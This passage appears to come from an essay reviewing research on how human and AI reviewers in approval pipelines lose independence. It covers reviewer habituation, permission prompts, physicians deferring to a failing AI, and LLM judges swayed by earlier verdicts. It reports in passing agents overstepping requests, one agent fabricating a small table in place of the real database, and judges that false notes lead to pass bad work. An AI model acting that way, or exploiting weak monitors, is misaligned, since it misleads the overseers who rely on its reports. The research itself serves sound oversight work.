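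None of these figures shows whether the reviewers let more mistakes through, because Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. Suppose that 72% of an agent's pull requests contain a flaw and reviewers approve only the other 28%. Approval would rise to 42% if the agent improved until 58% had a flaw and reviewers still caught every one. It would also rise to 42% if the agent stayed the same and reviewers began to miss one flawed pull request in five.

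Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation for rising approval rates. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left about half a comment less per review than before, while those with stable approval rates commented about as much as they had.

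That argument is weaker than it looks, because a comment usually means the reviewer found something to say, and a careful reader has less to say about good code. If the agents had improved, approvals would also have risen and comments fallen, with the biggest changes among the same people. The number of comments doesn't show whether a reviewer read everything and found nothing or didn't read the code.

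A better argument against justified trust is that approval was more closely tied to how many AI pull requests a person had reviewed than to the date. If updates to the agents were the main cause, the date should have mattered more. But practice can also improve the code, because a reviewer who gives the agent its tasks may learn which ones it does well and how to describe them.

The comparison with human-written code has a similar gap. If a project's best programmers started using agents that spring, their work would have moved from the human-written group to the AI-written group. Approval would then have risen for AI-written code and fallen for human-written code, even if no reviewer had changed standards.

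The third possibility is that reviewers were overworked and approved pull requests just to clear their queue. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing queue. But longer waits were barely related to approval, and overwork should have made reviewers more lenient with human-written code as well.

However, AI-written code may be easier to approve without careful review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that some practitioners say polished code passes review faster because it gets less attention. Others are more suspicious of AI-written code and review it more thoroughly. A tired reviewer could therefore become more lenient with the AI's neat code while staying strict with a colleague's untidy code.

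Habituation probably explains some of the rise, since the behavior of Anthropic's testers and the admissions of practitioners who take less care both suggest it. But the GitHub study doesn't show how much. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention because its testers clearly should have rejected the command. To be as certain about pull requests, researchers would have to trace later bugs back to the reviews that missed them, or plant known errors. The agents of 2025 were also much weaker than today's, so trust is now more often justified, although the rarer mistakes may be easier to miss.

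### When reviewers can see earlier comments

Pull request reviewers can normally see what earlier reviewers wrote. Scientific journals usually have referees work separately at first so they don't sway each other, so it is reasonable to ask whether programmers should do the same.

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested this with 85 developers. The researchers planted three bugs in one piece of code. Two were of a kind that reviewers rarely look for, where a missing value crashes the program, and the third was of a more common kind. Some developers, 21 in all, saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the missing-value bugs, and 13 of them found the other. Only 2 of the 17 who saw no comment found it.

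The researchers had expected the comment to distract people from the common bug. With the comment, 14 of 21 people found that bug, compared with 14 of 17 without it. The comment may have distracted people slightly, but a difference this size could easily be chance in such small groups. In a second piece of code, the comment pointed out a common kind of bug and made no detectable difference.

Spadini and colleagues conclude that visible comments act as useful reminders. This fits the earlier point about informational cascades, that a note giving a reason helps the next reviewer more than a tick does. But the comment in their study correctly reported a problem. An approval implies that there is nothing to find, so it could have the opposite effect on the next reviewer.

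The evidence on visible approvals is more limited. Spadini and colleagues cite Thongtanunam and Hassan's analysis of tens of thousands of code changes in two open-source systems. In that analysis, how often reviewers voted the same way as earlier reviewers was related to how prone the change was to defects, though other factors mattered more. The analysis was observational, so it can't show whether reviewers copied one another or independently noticed the same things.

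It would be more useful now to know what happens when the earlier approval comes from an AI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an AI reviewer at OpenAI reads every pull request and comments on 36% of those written entirely by Codex in the cloud. The other 64% reach people without a comment from it, and the article warns that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. The reviewer and the coding agent also run on the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots.

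In a survey about AI-written pull requests, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 9% of respondents used AI to help with reviewing, often so that people could focus on design and risk. This division of labour works only if the AI catches what people have stopped looking for. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives programmers the same flawed code with and without an AI's approval and counts how many find the flaw.

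The closest recent experiment varied who had written the code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that the author's seniority biased reviewers, but a note saying that AI had helped write the code did not. Reviewers might defer to an AI's approval only if they regard the AI as a senior colleague, but that is a guess.

### Which remedies anyone has tested

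Yu and colleagues suggest three measures but tested none of them. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the AI's pull requests, inspect long runs of approvals a second time, and show reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside data on later defects.

Rotating reviewers would slow habituation if habituation comes from one person seeing too much of the same thing. It would also lose what that person had learned about the agent's weaknesses, which matters if their trust in the agent was justified. Experiments on changing the decision-maker in failing investments gave mixed results, so there is little reason to expect a large benefit from rotation.

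Checking long runs of approvals works better for pull requests than for permission prompts. At an approval rate of 42%, ten approvals in a row would happen by chance about once in 5,000 sets of ten, so such a run is worth checking. At 97%, even 50 in a row would happen about one time in five. For prompts, sending randomly chosen approvals to a fresh reviewer makes more sense, as reviewers' time allows.

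Showing people the defects later found in work they approved is the most promising of the three suggestions, because expecting individual feedback removed the loss of effort in Cymek's 2018 monitoring experiment. For this to work, someone has to trace each defect back to the review where it was missed.

Another idea is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Yan (2026) tested one version of this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the ten that a language model passed on, which included all seven that went too far. A third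 began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they also lowered the share of unrequested actions that people stopped, from 60% among those who approved everything one at a time to about 40% among those who set rules. The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

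The second group's results are a reason for caution about automatic review, because removing the harmless prompts did not make people stricter about the rest. Seven of the group's ten prompts concerned actions nobody had requested, yet participants stopped only 54% of these. Some may have been happy with the extra help, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, so these actions are a poor stand-in for a command that wipes a database.

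Plans are another kind of larger decision, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people think about them. Nobody seems to have tested whether people catch more dangerous actions in a plan than in a series of prompts. A plan also can't include a command that the agent only generates later.

Finally, approval prompts could be more informative. In one scenario used by Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The request looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests like this one. Adding the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of what the agent had done reduced this to 32.5%. A version that also stated the combined consequence reduced it to 24%, although the further drop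 from 32.5% could be due to chance.

People took about 33 seconds to answer the best prompt, compared with 16 for the ordinary one, and they also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. A programmer who sees a hundred prompts a day would spend almost half an hour more reading them, and she may well switch them off to avoid that. OpenAI's automatic reviewer left three requests out of 10,000 to a person, and using the best prompt for those three would add less than a minute in total.

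## Physicians who judge before they see the AI's answer

In theory, asking reviewers for a verdict before they see anyone else's should keep it independent, as with linear sequential unmasking for fingerprints. Asking for the verdict first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements so that people have to think the case through.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this method in a trial with physicians whose AI system was getting steadily worse, and found that judging first did not help them (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, November 2026).

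### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians) listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Schlicker and colleagues told them that an AI system with 96% accuracy in testing would help, but the researchers had set the AI's answers themselves. The AI was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

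Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others listened, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the two middle blocks, when the AI was 60% and 50% accurate, participants using it did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The accuracy of the judge-first group's initial answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness and harder recordings probably don't explain the fall.

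In the last block, the judge-first group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. But with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, a gap this large would arise about 9% of the time even if the order made no difference. Over all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well. These results suggest that judging first didn't help, but they are too weak to show that it did harm.

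In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so anyone who switched to its answer went from right to wrong. People working without the AI were right more than 58% of the time, which means the judge-first group changed at least one in ten of its correct first answers to the AI's wrong ones.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants, three from each group, mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

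### Why trust outlasted the reliable period

As the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, participants' average trust in it dropped only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The judge-first group lost confidence in their own initial answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although those answers were about as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians questioned their own judgement rather than the AI's.

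They had some reason to. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is the one that is right are:

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 to 1

She should therefore change her answer. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, the odds are 2 to 1 in her favour and she should keep her answer. Unless somebody tells her the correct answers, her main clue is how often she and the AI disagree. In this example, they would disagree about three times in the first ten recordings, four or five times in the second ten, five times in the third and seven or eight times in the last. She could easily attribute one or two extra disagreements to a run of difficult cases.

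The trial can't show how much of the trust came from the AI's good first block and how much from the advertised 96%. Separating the two would require another group that worked with the failing system from the start. Reviewers in an approval pipeline usually have both reasons for trust, and they may have seen the system work reliably for months rather than for ten recordings.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists in hospitals used an AI system that detects pulmonary embolisms (blockages in the arteries of the lungs). When the AI detected an embolism, radiologists at first disagreed nearly 30% of the time, but by the second year only about 13% of the time. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or begun to check less carefully. If they were checking less carefully, a sudden fault in the software would do more damage in the second year than in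 the first.

Judging first could still help a hospital notice such a fault, even if it doesn't help the individual physician. If 24 physicians like the one in the example each saw ten patients, their first answers would differ from the AI's in about 72 of 240 cases when the AI was 90% accurate, and in about 108 when it was 60% accurate. The hospital could see this change in the totals, although no single physician could be sure of it. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

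Having physicians judge before they see the AI's answer works only if the software saves that first judgment. If the file contains only the final one, the next reviewer sees an AI proposal and a physician's confirmation, and may count two opinions when there is only one.

### Where cognitive forcing has worked

In the best-known experiment supporting cognitive forcing, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

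| How well people identified the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was usually right. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That could be a good trade when a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal, as in a decision to arrest somebody, but a poor one for a low-stakes choice such as what to have for lunch.

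Forcing also made the system less pleasant to use, and participants rated it as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy demanding mental work gained the most from forcing, but they too liked it less than immediate suggestions. A busy physician who has to enter an answer forty times a day might start entering anything just to see the AI's answer, much as programmers click through permission prompts.

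Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three kinds of forcing, so their experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a pause. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) also cites a 2014 trial in which forcing did not reduce errors among medical students.

The results probably differ partly because some of the AI's answers were easier to check than others. Anyone who looks at the plate can see a pile of rice that the AI missed, but a physician who is unsure about a faint heart murmur may be just as unsure after replaying the recording. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, similarly hypothesizes that across medicine, AI helps most when a clinician can check its output easily, for example by looking at a marked spot on a mammogram. Checking a well-written diagnosis can take almost as much reasoning as making one.

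The AI's accuracy matters too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the parts about the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

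In the judge-first group, the physicians' initial answers scored 75%, while the AI alone scored about 90% (the paper also gives 87%). Moving towards the AI's opinion therefore usually improved an answer, whereas in the last block of the heart-sound trial it always made the answer worse. Any comparison of the two orders depends heavily on how accurate the AI is in that test. A hospital that chooses the order with the better average may be choosing the one that works worst when the AI fails.

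### First opinions that people abandon

A first judgement offers little protection if the person has almost nothing to base it on. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They had to guess each answer before they could talk to a language model, and those guesses were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

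The researchers arranged the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of the four each person received. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the 75% they would have achieved by copying its answers. Everyone had given their own answer first, so the experiment can't show what difference that made, but it didn't stop people from deferring to the model.

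Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for *both* answers before the conversation. Afterwards, they got 73% right, compared with 69% for the rest, but the arguments had no significant effect on overall improvement. They did do better when the model's own answer was wrong, and they moved less towards its answer in general. Their average shift would take somebody from 50% to 74% sure that the model was right, compared with 83% for people who hadn't read the arguments.

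Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis that showed this advantage, so the result needs to be replicated. But the idea is sensible, because an argument for the other side, unlike a guess, gives people a specific reason to doubt the model.

Some people gave up correct answers, but others found the model's mistakes by questioning it. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had noticed contradictions in the model's responses, pieced together the answer from information in those responses, or both. In another 20, the model had changed its answer to the right one. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work with more capable models. Their study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

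### First opinions that people defend

Experts may rely on AI too little rather than too much. In *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

That resembles escalation of commitment on a small scale, except that the commitment is to a provisional answer rather than a failed investment. *The Devil's Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that late AI advice makes a contradiction more obvious and can threaten a senior expert's professional identity. If the veterinary radiologists simply had good reasons for their answers, they should have resisted wrong advice more than right advice.

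People can also compromise between their first opinion and the AI's. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. An even split is reasonable when the two estimates are equally good and independent, but on average people give advice a weight of only about 0.3.

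In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to make such estimates alone, and then again with an AI two weeks later. The experts' first estimates and the AI's influenced their final answers almost equally. The AI improved accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time a wrong AI estimate replaced a correct first one. Some of those reversals might have happened without the AI, because people's estimates vary from day to day. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so the number is unknown.

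More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their first estimates. Time pressure made people rely on it more. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a sharper difference by experience in detecting brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI gave false warnings. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. Only nine people took part, so this is weak evidence about experience in general.

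Physicians can also hold too firmly to their own judgment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier study in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and the predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. The radiologists also didn't account for the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If a radiologist and an AI have both examined the same blurred X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

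### Finishing the work before seeing the answer

The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that the timing of the research matters as well as the order of the verdicts. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, again with two possible answers. Participants first stated how confident they were in each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which they knew were usually right. They looked for evidence online only after that, for up to about 20 minutes.

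After this research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any part of GPT-4's reasoning made people surer of its conclusion. Half of the participants also received questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. They got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others.

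Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the answers, although two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show that people research better alone, but its results suggest a more useful way of combining people with AI.

Suppose a person who is right 73% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time work separately and make independent errors. They will agree on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be right. A third reviewer can then concentrate on the other 38%. If the person reads the AI's answer first and is swayed by it, the two will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that the answer is right.

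Breast screening often works this way, with two radiologists reading each mammogram separately and a further review if they disagree. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) instead showed four second readers the marks left by an AI or by another radiologist. The second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors and made 68 of the 1,314 correct readings wrong. No second readers worked without the marks, so the study can't show how many more errors they might have caught that way.

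When hiding the first result is impractical, telling second readers that it came from an AI is a partial remedy. Second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading from the AI as one from a colleague. When they knew that the marks came from the AI, they corrected an error in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know the source. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, however, the supposed source of a label made no difference. This may be because radiologists know more about the kinds of mistakes their software makes.

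Hiding the AI's result from a reviewer until they have finished is harder than it sounds. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a system whose list of waiting cases showed which mammograms the AI had classified as normal. Some radiologists, who therefore knew the AI's result before opening any images, read all of those mammograms together in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to other software for the rest.

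A physician's answer can also influence the AI's. In the judge-first group of the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians pasted their own answers into GPT-4 along with the case. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. Physicians who hoped for a second opinion may therefore have received a repeat of their own. Sending the AI the case alone would have avoided this.

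## Language-model judges that are shown an earlier score

Someone pasted the physicians' answers into GPT-4's prompt, but software can also pass on an earlier verdict without anyone deciding that it should. A language-model judge, which scores or approves another system's output, often receives other text along with the item under review.

A tool that sends rejected drafts back for revision may attach the attempt number and the last score. A cheap classifier may label each item before a better model judges it, and the label is passed along with the item. In a long session, a judge's own previous verdicts remain in its context. At the insurer, an AI checker might receive "handler: approved" along with the plumber's bill because the database keeps both in one record.

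Some designers deliberately show the reviewing model the earlier result. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to find personal information in web traffic. Its reviewing stage receives the first stage's labels so that it can correct them instead of starting again. This saves work, but the reviewer is no longer independent of the first stage.

### Random scores below the pass mark

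Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether seeing an earlier score changes a judge's rating of the same text. They used 20 decent but not outstanding texts, five each from summarising, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight language models rated the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

In the first of three conditions, the judge's prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules. The second condition added that the text was a revision. The third also gave the attempt number and the prior score, which the researchers had picked at random from between 0 and 3.99. Each model rated each text 100 times per condition at each of four settings for how random its output was. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

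The third condition lowered ratings from seven of the eight models compared with no history. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but less than 0.1 for two other models. Because many texts were close to the pass mark, small drops could change the decision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22.29 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.40. Ratings of code reviews hardly changed. Thousands of repeats make the averages precise for these texts, but there were only 20 texts, so other material could give quite different results.

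A judge may have some reason to lower its rating in this situation. It couldn't detect that the score was random, and a low score from a previous reviewer is normally evidence of a problem. But the score supposedly belonged to an earlier draft, and people revise drafts to fix their problems, so it should have counted for little.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is anchoring in the strict sense of a pull towards a number. When GPT-4.1 rated one piece of creative writing, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered its rating about as much as one of 3.9 did, so the model may have been responding only to the fact that the text had failed before. On a summary about relativity, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. The third condition also included the attempt number, so some of the drop may come from telling the model that the text was a fourth attempt.

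The main experiment's biggest limitation for approval pipelines is that it doesn't test the effect of an earlier acceptance. Every earlier score was a rejection, because Kapetanovic and colleagues were imitating a revision loop, where a draft that passes doesn't come back. In an approval pipeline, the items that pass go on to the next reviewer.

### Wrong labels on real messages

A second test by Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 messages from a system that checks whether companies' messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got 219 of them right and 222 wrong, and GPT-4.1 then judged them again.

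The classifier mislabeled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors (21.62%) when it was not shown the classifier's label, but only 25 (11.26%) when it was.

For the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers made up a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without seeing a label. When shown the wrong label, it switched to that label for 17 of the 167, or 10.18%. None of the 219 messages was compliant, so some of the invented labels must have marked a violating message as compliant. Those labels amount to an early acceptance, but the results don't separate them from labels that named the wrong kind of violation.

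GPT-4.1 was also no better at this task than the classifier it was checking. Its unaided results add up to 215 correct answers out of 441, against the classifier's 219. A reviewer that is no more accurate than the classifier has little reason to overrule it, and a better reviewer might have kept its own answer more often.

### Why instructions gave mixed results

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One made GPT-4.1 analyse each criterion step by step before deciding. The other warned it to disregard earlier scores and other history. On the messages, they had these effects:

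| Addition to the prompt | Classifier's errors corrected: label hidden | Same, wrong label shown | Other messages judged correctly: label hidden | Same, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

With step-by-step analysis, GPT-4.1 corrected more of the classifier's errors but also made more mistakes on messages the classifier had got right, even when the label was hidden. So the analysis changed how GPT-4.1 classified messages in general and did not make it ignore the label. The warning worked better, since a wrong label no longer reduced accuracy on the 219 messages, although it still led GPT-4.1 to correct fewer of the other 222.

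On the relativity summary, neither the warning nor step-by-step analysis helped. Mentioning an earlier low score lowered the rating by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. With the warning, GPT-4.1's rating no longer depended on how high the earlier score was, but mentioning any earlier score still lowered it. Someone who tested only whether an earlier 3 led to a higher rating than an earlier 1 would have concluded that the warning had worked.

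Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt where the workflow allows it. Omitting an earlier score prevents it from influencing the judge. An instruction might work for one model and task but fail for another, so each combination needs its own test.

A judge can still make the same mistake as the classifier when it isn't shown the classifier's label. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label for 66% of the 222 messages even when it had not seen that label. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers some evidence that using a different model can help. Song planted 150 errors in code and documents that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's best model did not do significantly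 worse than the mixed pair, so that model may just have been the better reviewer.

### When the earlier verdict is an approval

The most direct evidence on early acceptance comes from software security. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. They kept the code the same and added a sentence saying that an automated analysis had marked it SAFE or VULNERABLE. A milder version said only that the code had or had not passed its security checks.

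Compared with no earlier verdict, the "SAFE" sentence lowered the share of vulnerabilities detected in C and C++ code by 12 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 points for Qwen3 Coder. When the models were told only that the code had passed its checks, the drops were about 2 and 5 points, respectively. Telling a model that earlier checks passed may therefore weaken its review less than giving it an explicit verdict.

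Not every model followed the earlier verdict. GPT 5.2 detected about as many vulnerabilities as usual after a verdict of "SAFE", but its detection rate fell by 9 points after "VULNERABLE". Anyone who adds an earlier verdict to a prompt therefore can't safely assume which way it will shift the results.

The labels mostly changed how readily a model called code vulnerable, and hardly affected how well it could tell vulnerable code from safe code. Howard and colleagues found the same pattern when people compared faces. Shahriar and colleagues regard this pattern as evidence of bias, because a model that used the warning to look harder would find more real flaws without raising more false alarms. But the pattern alone doesn't show that the models gave the label too much weight, since a reviewer who treats an earlier verdict as evidence will also flag more code of both kinds after a warning and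 less after an approval.

The models were also poor at detecting vulnerabilities themselves. Half the C and C++ samples were vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of the code that the models flagged actually was, so their accuracy in flagging code was close to chance. The label had a larger effect for flaws that require following a program's logic than for those with a recognisable pattern, which again suggests that judges rely on a label when they are unsure.

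### Judges that can check for themselves

If uncertainty is the problem, a judge that can find out the answer should resist a wrong label. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and open files to see whether an AI agent had done its task.

In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the rows, checked some of the records and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. Brown and colleagues then gave the judge the same work with a note saying that a domain expert had verified that the agent did not succeed. The judge again found all 200 records in place but failed the work with a confidence of 0.70, explaining that it would "defer to the expert's judgment".

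The full experiment used four judges and about 980 pieces of work from five sets of tasks. Each judge first gave its verdict without a note, and then with a confident note that contradicted that verdict. The notes overturned about a quarter of the verdicts that had been correct:

| Judge | Correct passes overturned by a false report of failure | Correct fails overturned by a false report of success |
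|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 12% |

The last column is the closest to an early acceptance. In four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were more likely to fail good work after a false report of failure than to pass bad work after a false report of success. In the fifth, where agents fix bugs in real software, false reports of success overturned 36% of correct fails, while false reports of failure overturned 21% of correct passes. Brown and colleagues suspect that the agents' own passing tests made bad fixes easier to excuse. Coding agents also submit bug fixes for approval every day.

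Of the four judges, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate when shown no note, but it also changed its correct verdicts most often when shown one. Sonnet 4.6 may look steadier than it is, because it had produced the work being judged in two of the five sets. Newer models have replaced both and may respond differently.

### Why the judges gave in

Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it, as it had with the customer records. In about 11%, it searched less. For these judges, the earlier score did harm mainly by influencing the verdict and only occasionally by reducing the judge's effort.

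In one of the cases of reduced effort, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but made up a table of 12 employees and analysed that instead. When the judge saw no note about an earlier review, it queried the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. After reading a note that an expert had found all the requirements met, it made 11 checks instead of 30 and never looked at the real tables. It noticed that the data seemed to be a sample, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

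Telling a judge to investigate more may not help. The Claude judges were more likely to defer to the earlier score on runs where they took more steps, while the other two judges were less likely to. Longer investigations may not cause the deference, though. Difficult cases probably take more steps and leave more room for doubt, and a judge whose findings contradict an expert may run extra checks before deferring.

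The wording of the note mattered more. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error appeared in failed work. It marked roughly half of the types it had previously left blank when a note asserted that every type was present, compared with less than a quarter when a note asked it to check for them. The model also gave more weight to a claim from a domain expert than to the same claim from an earlier language-model judge. If the insurer's first AI reviewer has to pass a message to the second, "check the address on the bill" is safer than "the bill is correct".

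The note led the four judges to abandon about 8% of their correct verdicts even when its writer admitted to having only skimmed the work.

### Whether to hide the verdict or teach the judge to question it

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The best was a single line saying that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. With that line, a note overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. A set of written rules drawn from the judge's past runs reduced the share to 8%. Making the judge cite evidence for every requirement, or having a second pass audit its fail verdicts, reduced it only to 16%. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers knew what kind of note they were defending against.

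The single-line instruction also reduced useful corrections. When Sonnet 4.6 had been wrong without a note, the contradicting note led it to the right answer 30% of the time, but only 12% of the time with the instruction. Across the four judges, about a third of such corrections came from better investigation. In one case, the judge could not open a web page and had assumed the agent's claim about it was true. With the note, it found an archived copy and saw that the claim was false.

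Brown and colleagues therefore argue against simply hiding earlier verdicts. They would prefer judges that change a verdict only when the judge's own evidence supports the change, but none of the remedies they tried achieved this. An earlier score can also help. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers rated scientific papers more accurately when given the human reviewers' score. In a check with supplied scores from 1 to 4, the AI reviewers copied the score only about 32% of the time.

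Whether showing a verdict helps depends on how often it is right when it contradicts the judge. At the rates for Sonnet 4.6, a contradicting note turns 18% of right answers wrong and 30% of wrong answers right. If the note is right in a share *q* of disagreements, it improves accuracy when:

0.30*q* > 0.18(1 − *q*), or *q* > 37.5%

When the choice is between pass and fail, an earlier reviewer who is as accurate as the judge will be right in half of the cases where the two disagree, so showing this judge the earlier verdict would make it more accurate.

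That is still a poor reason to show the judge an earlier verdict in an approval pipeline. A judge that sees the first verdict and adopts it removes the disagreement that would have sent the case to a third reviewer. The organisation can instead give the earlier verdict to the third reviewer, or to a fresh copy of the judge after the first copy has answered.

### When the job is to combine earlier verdicts

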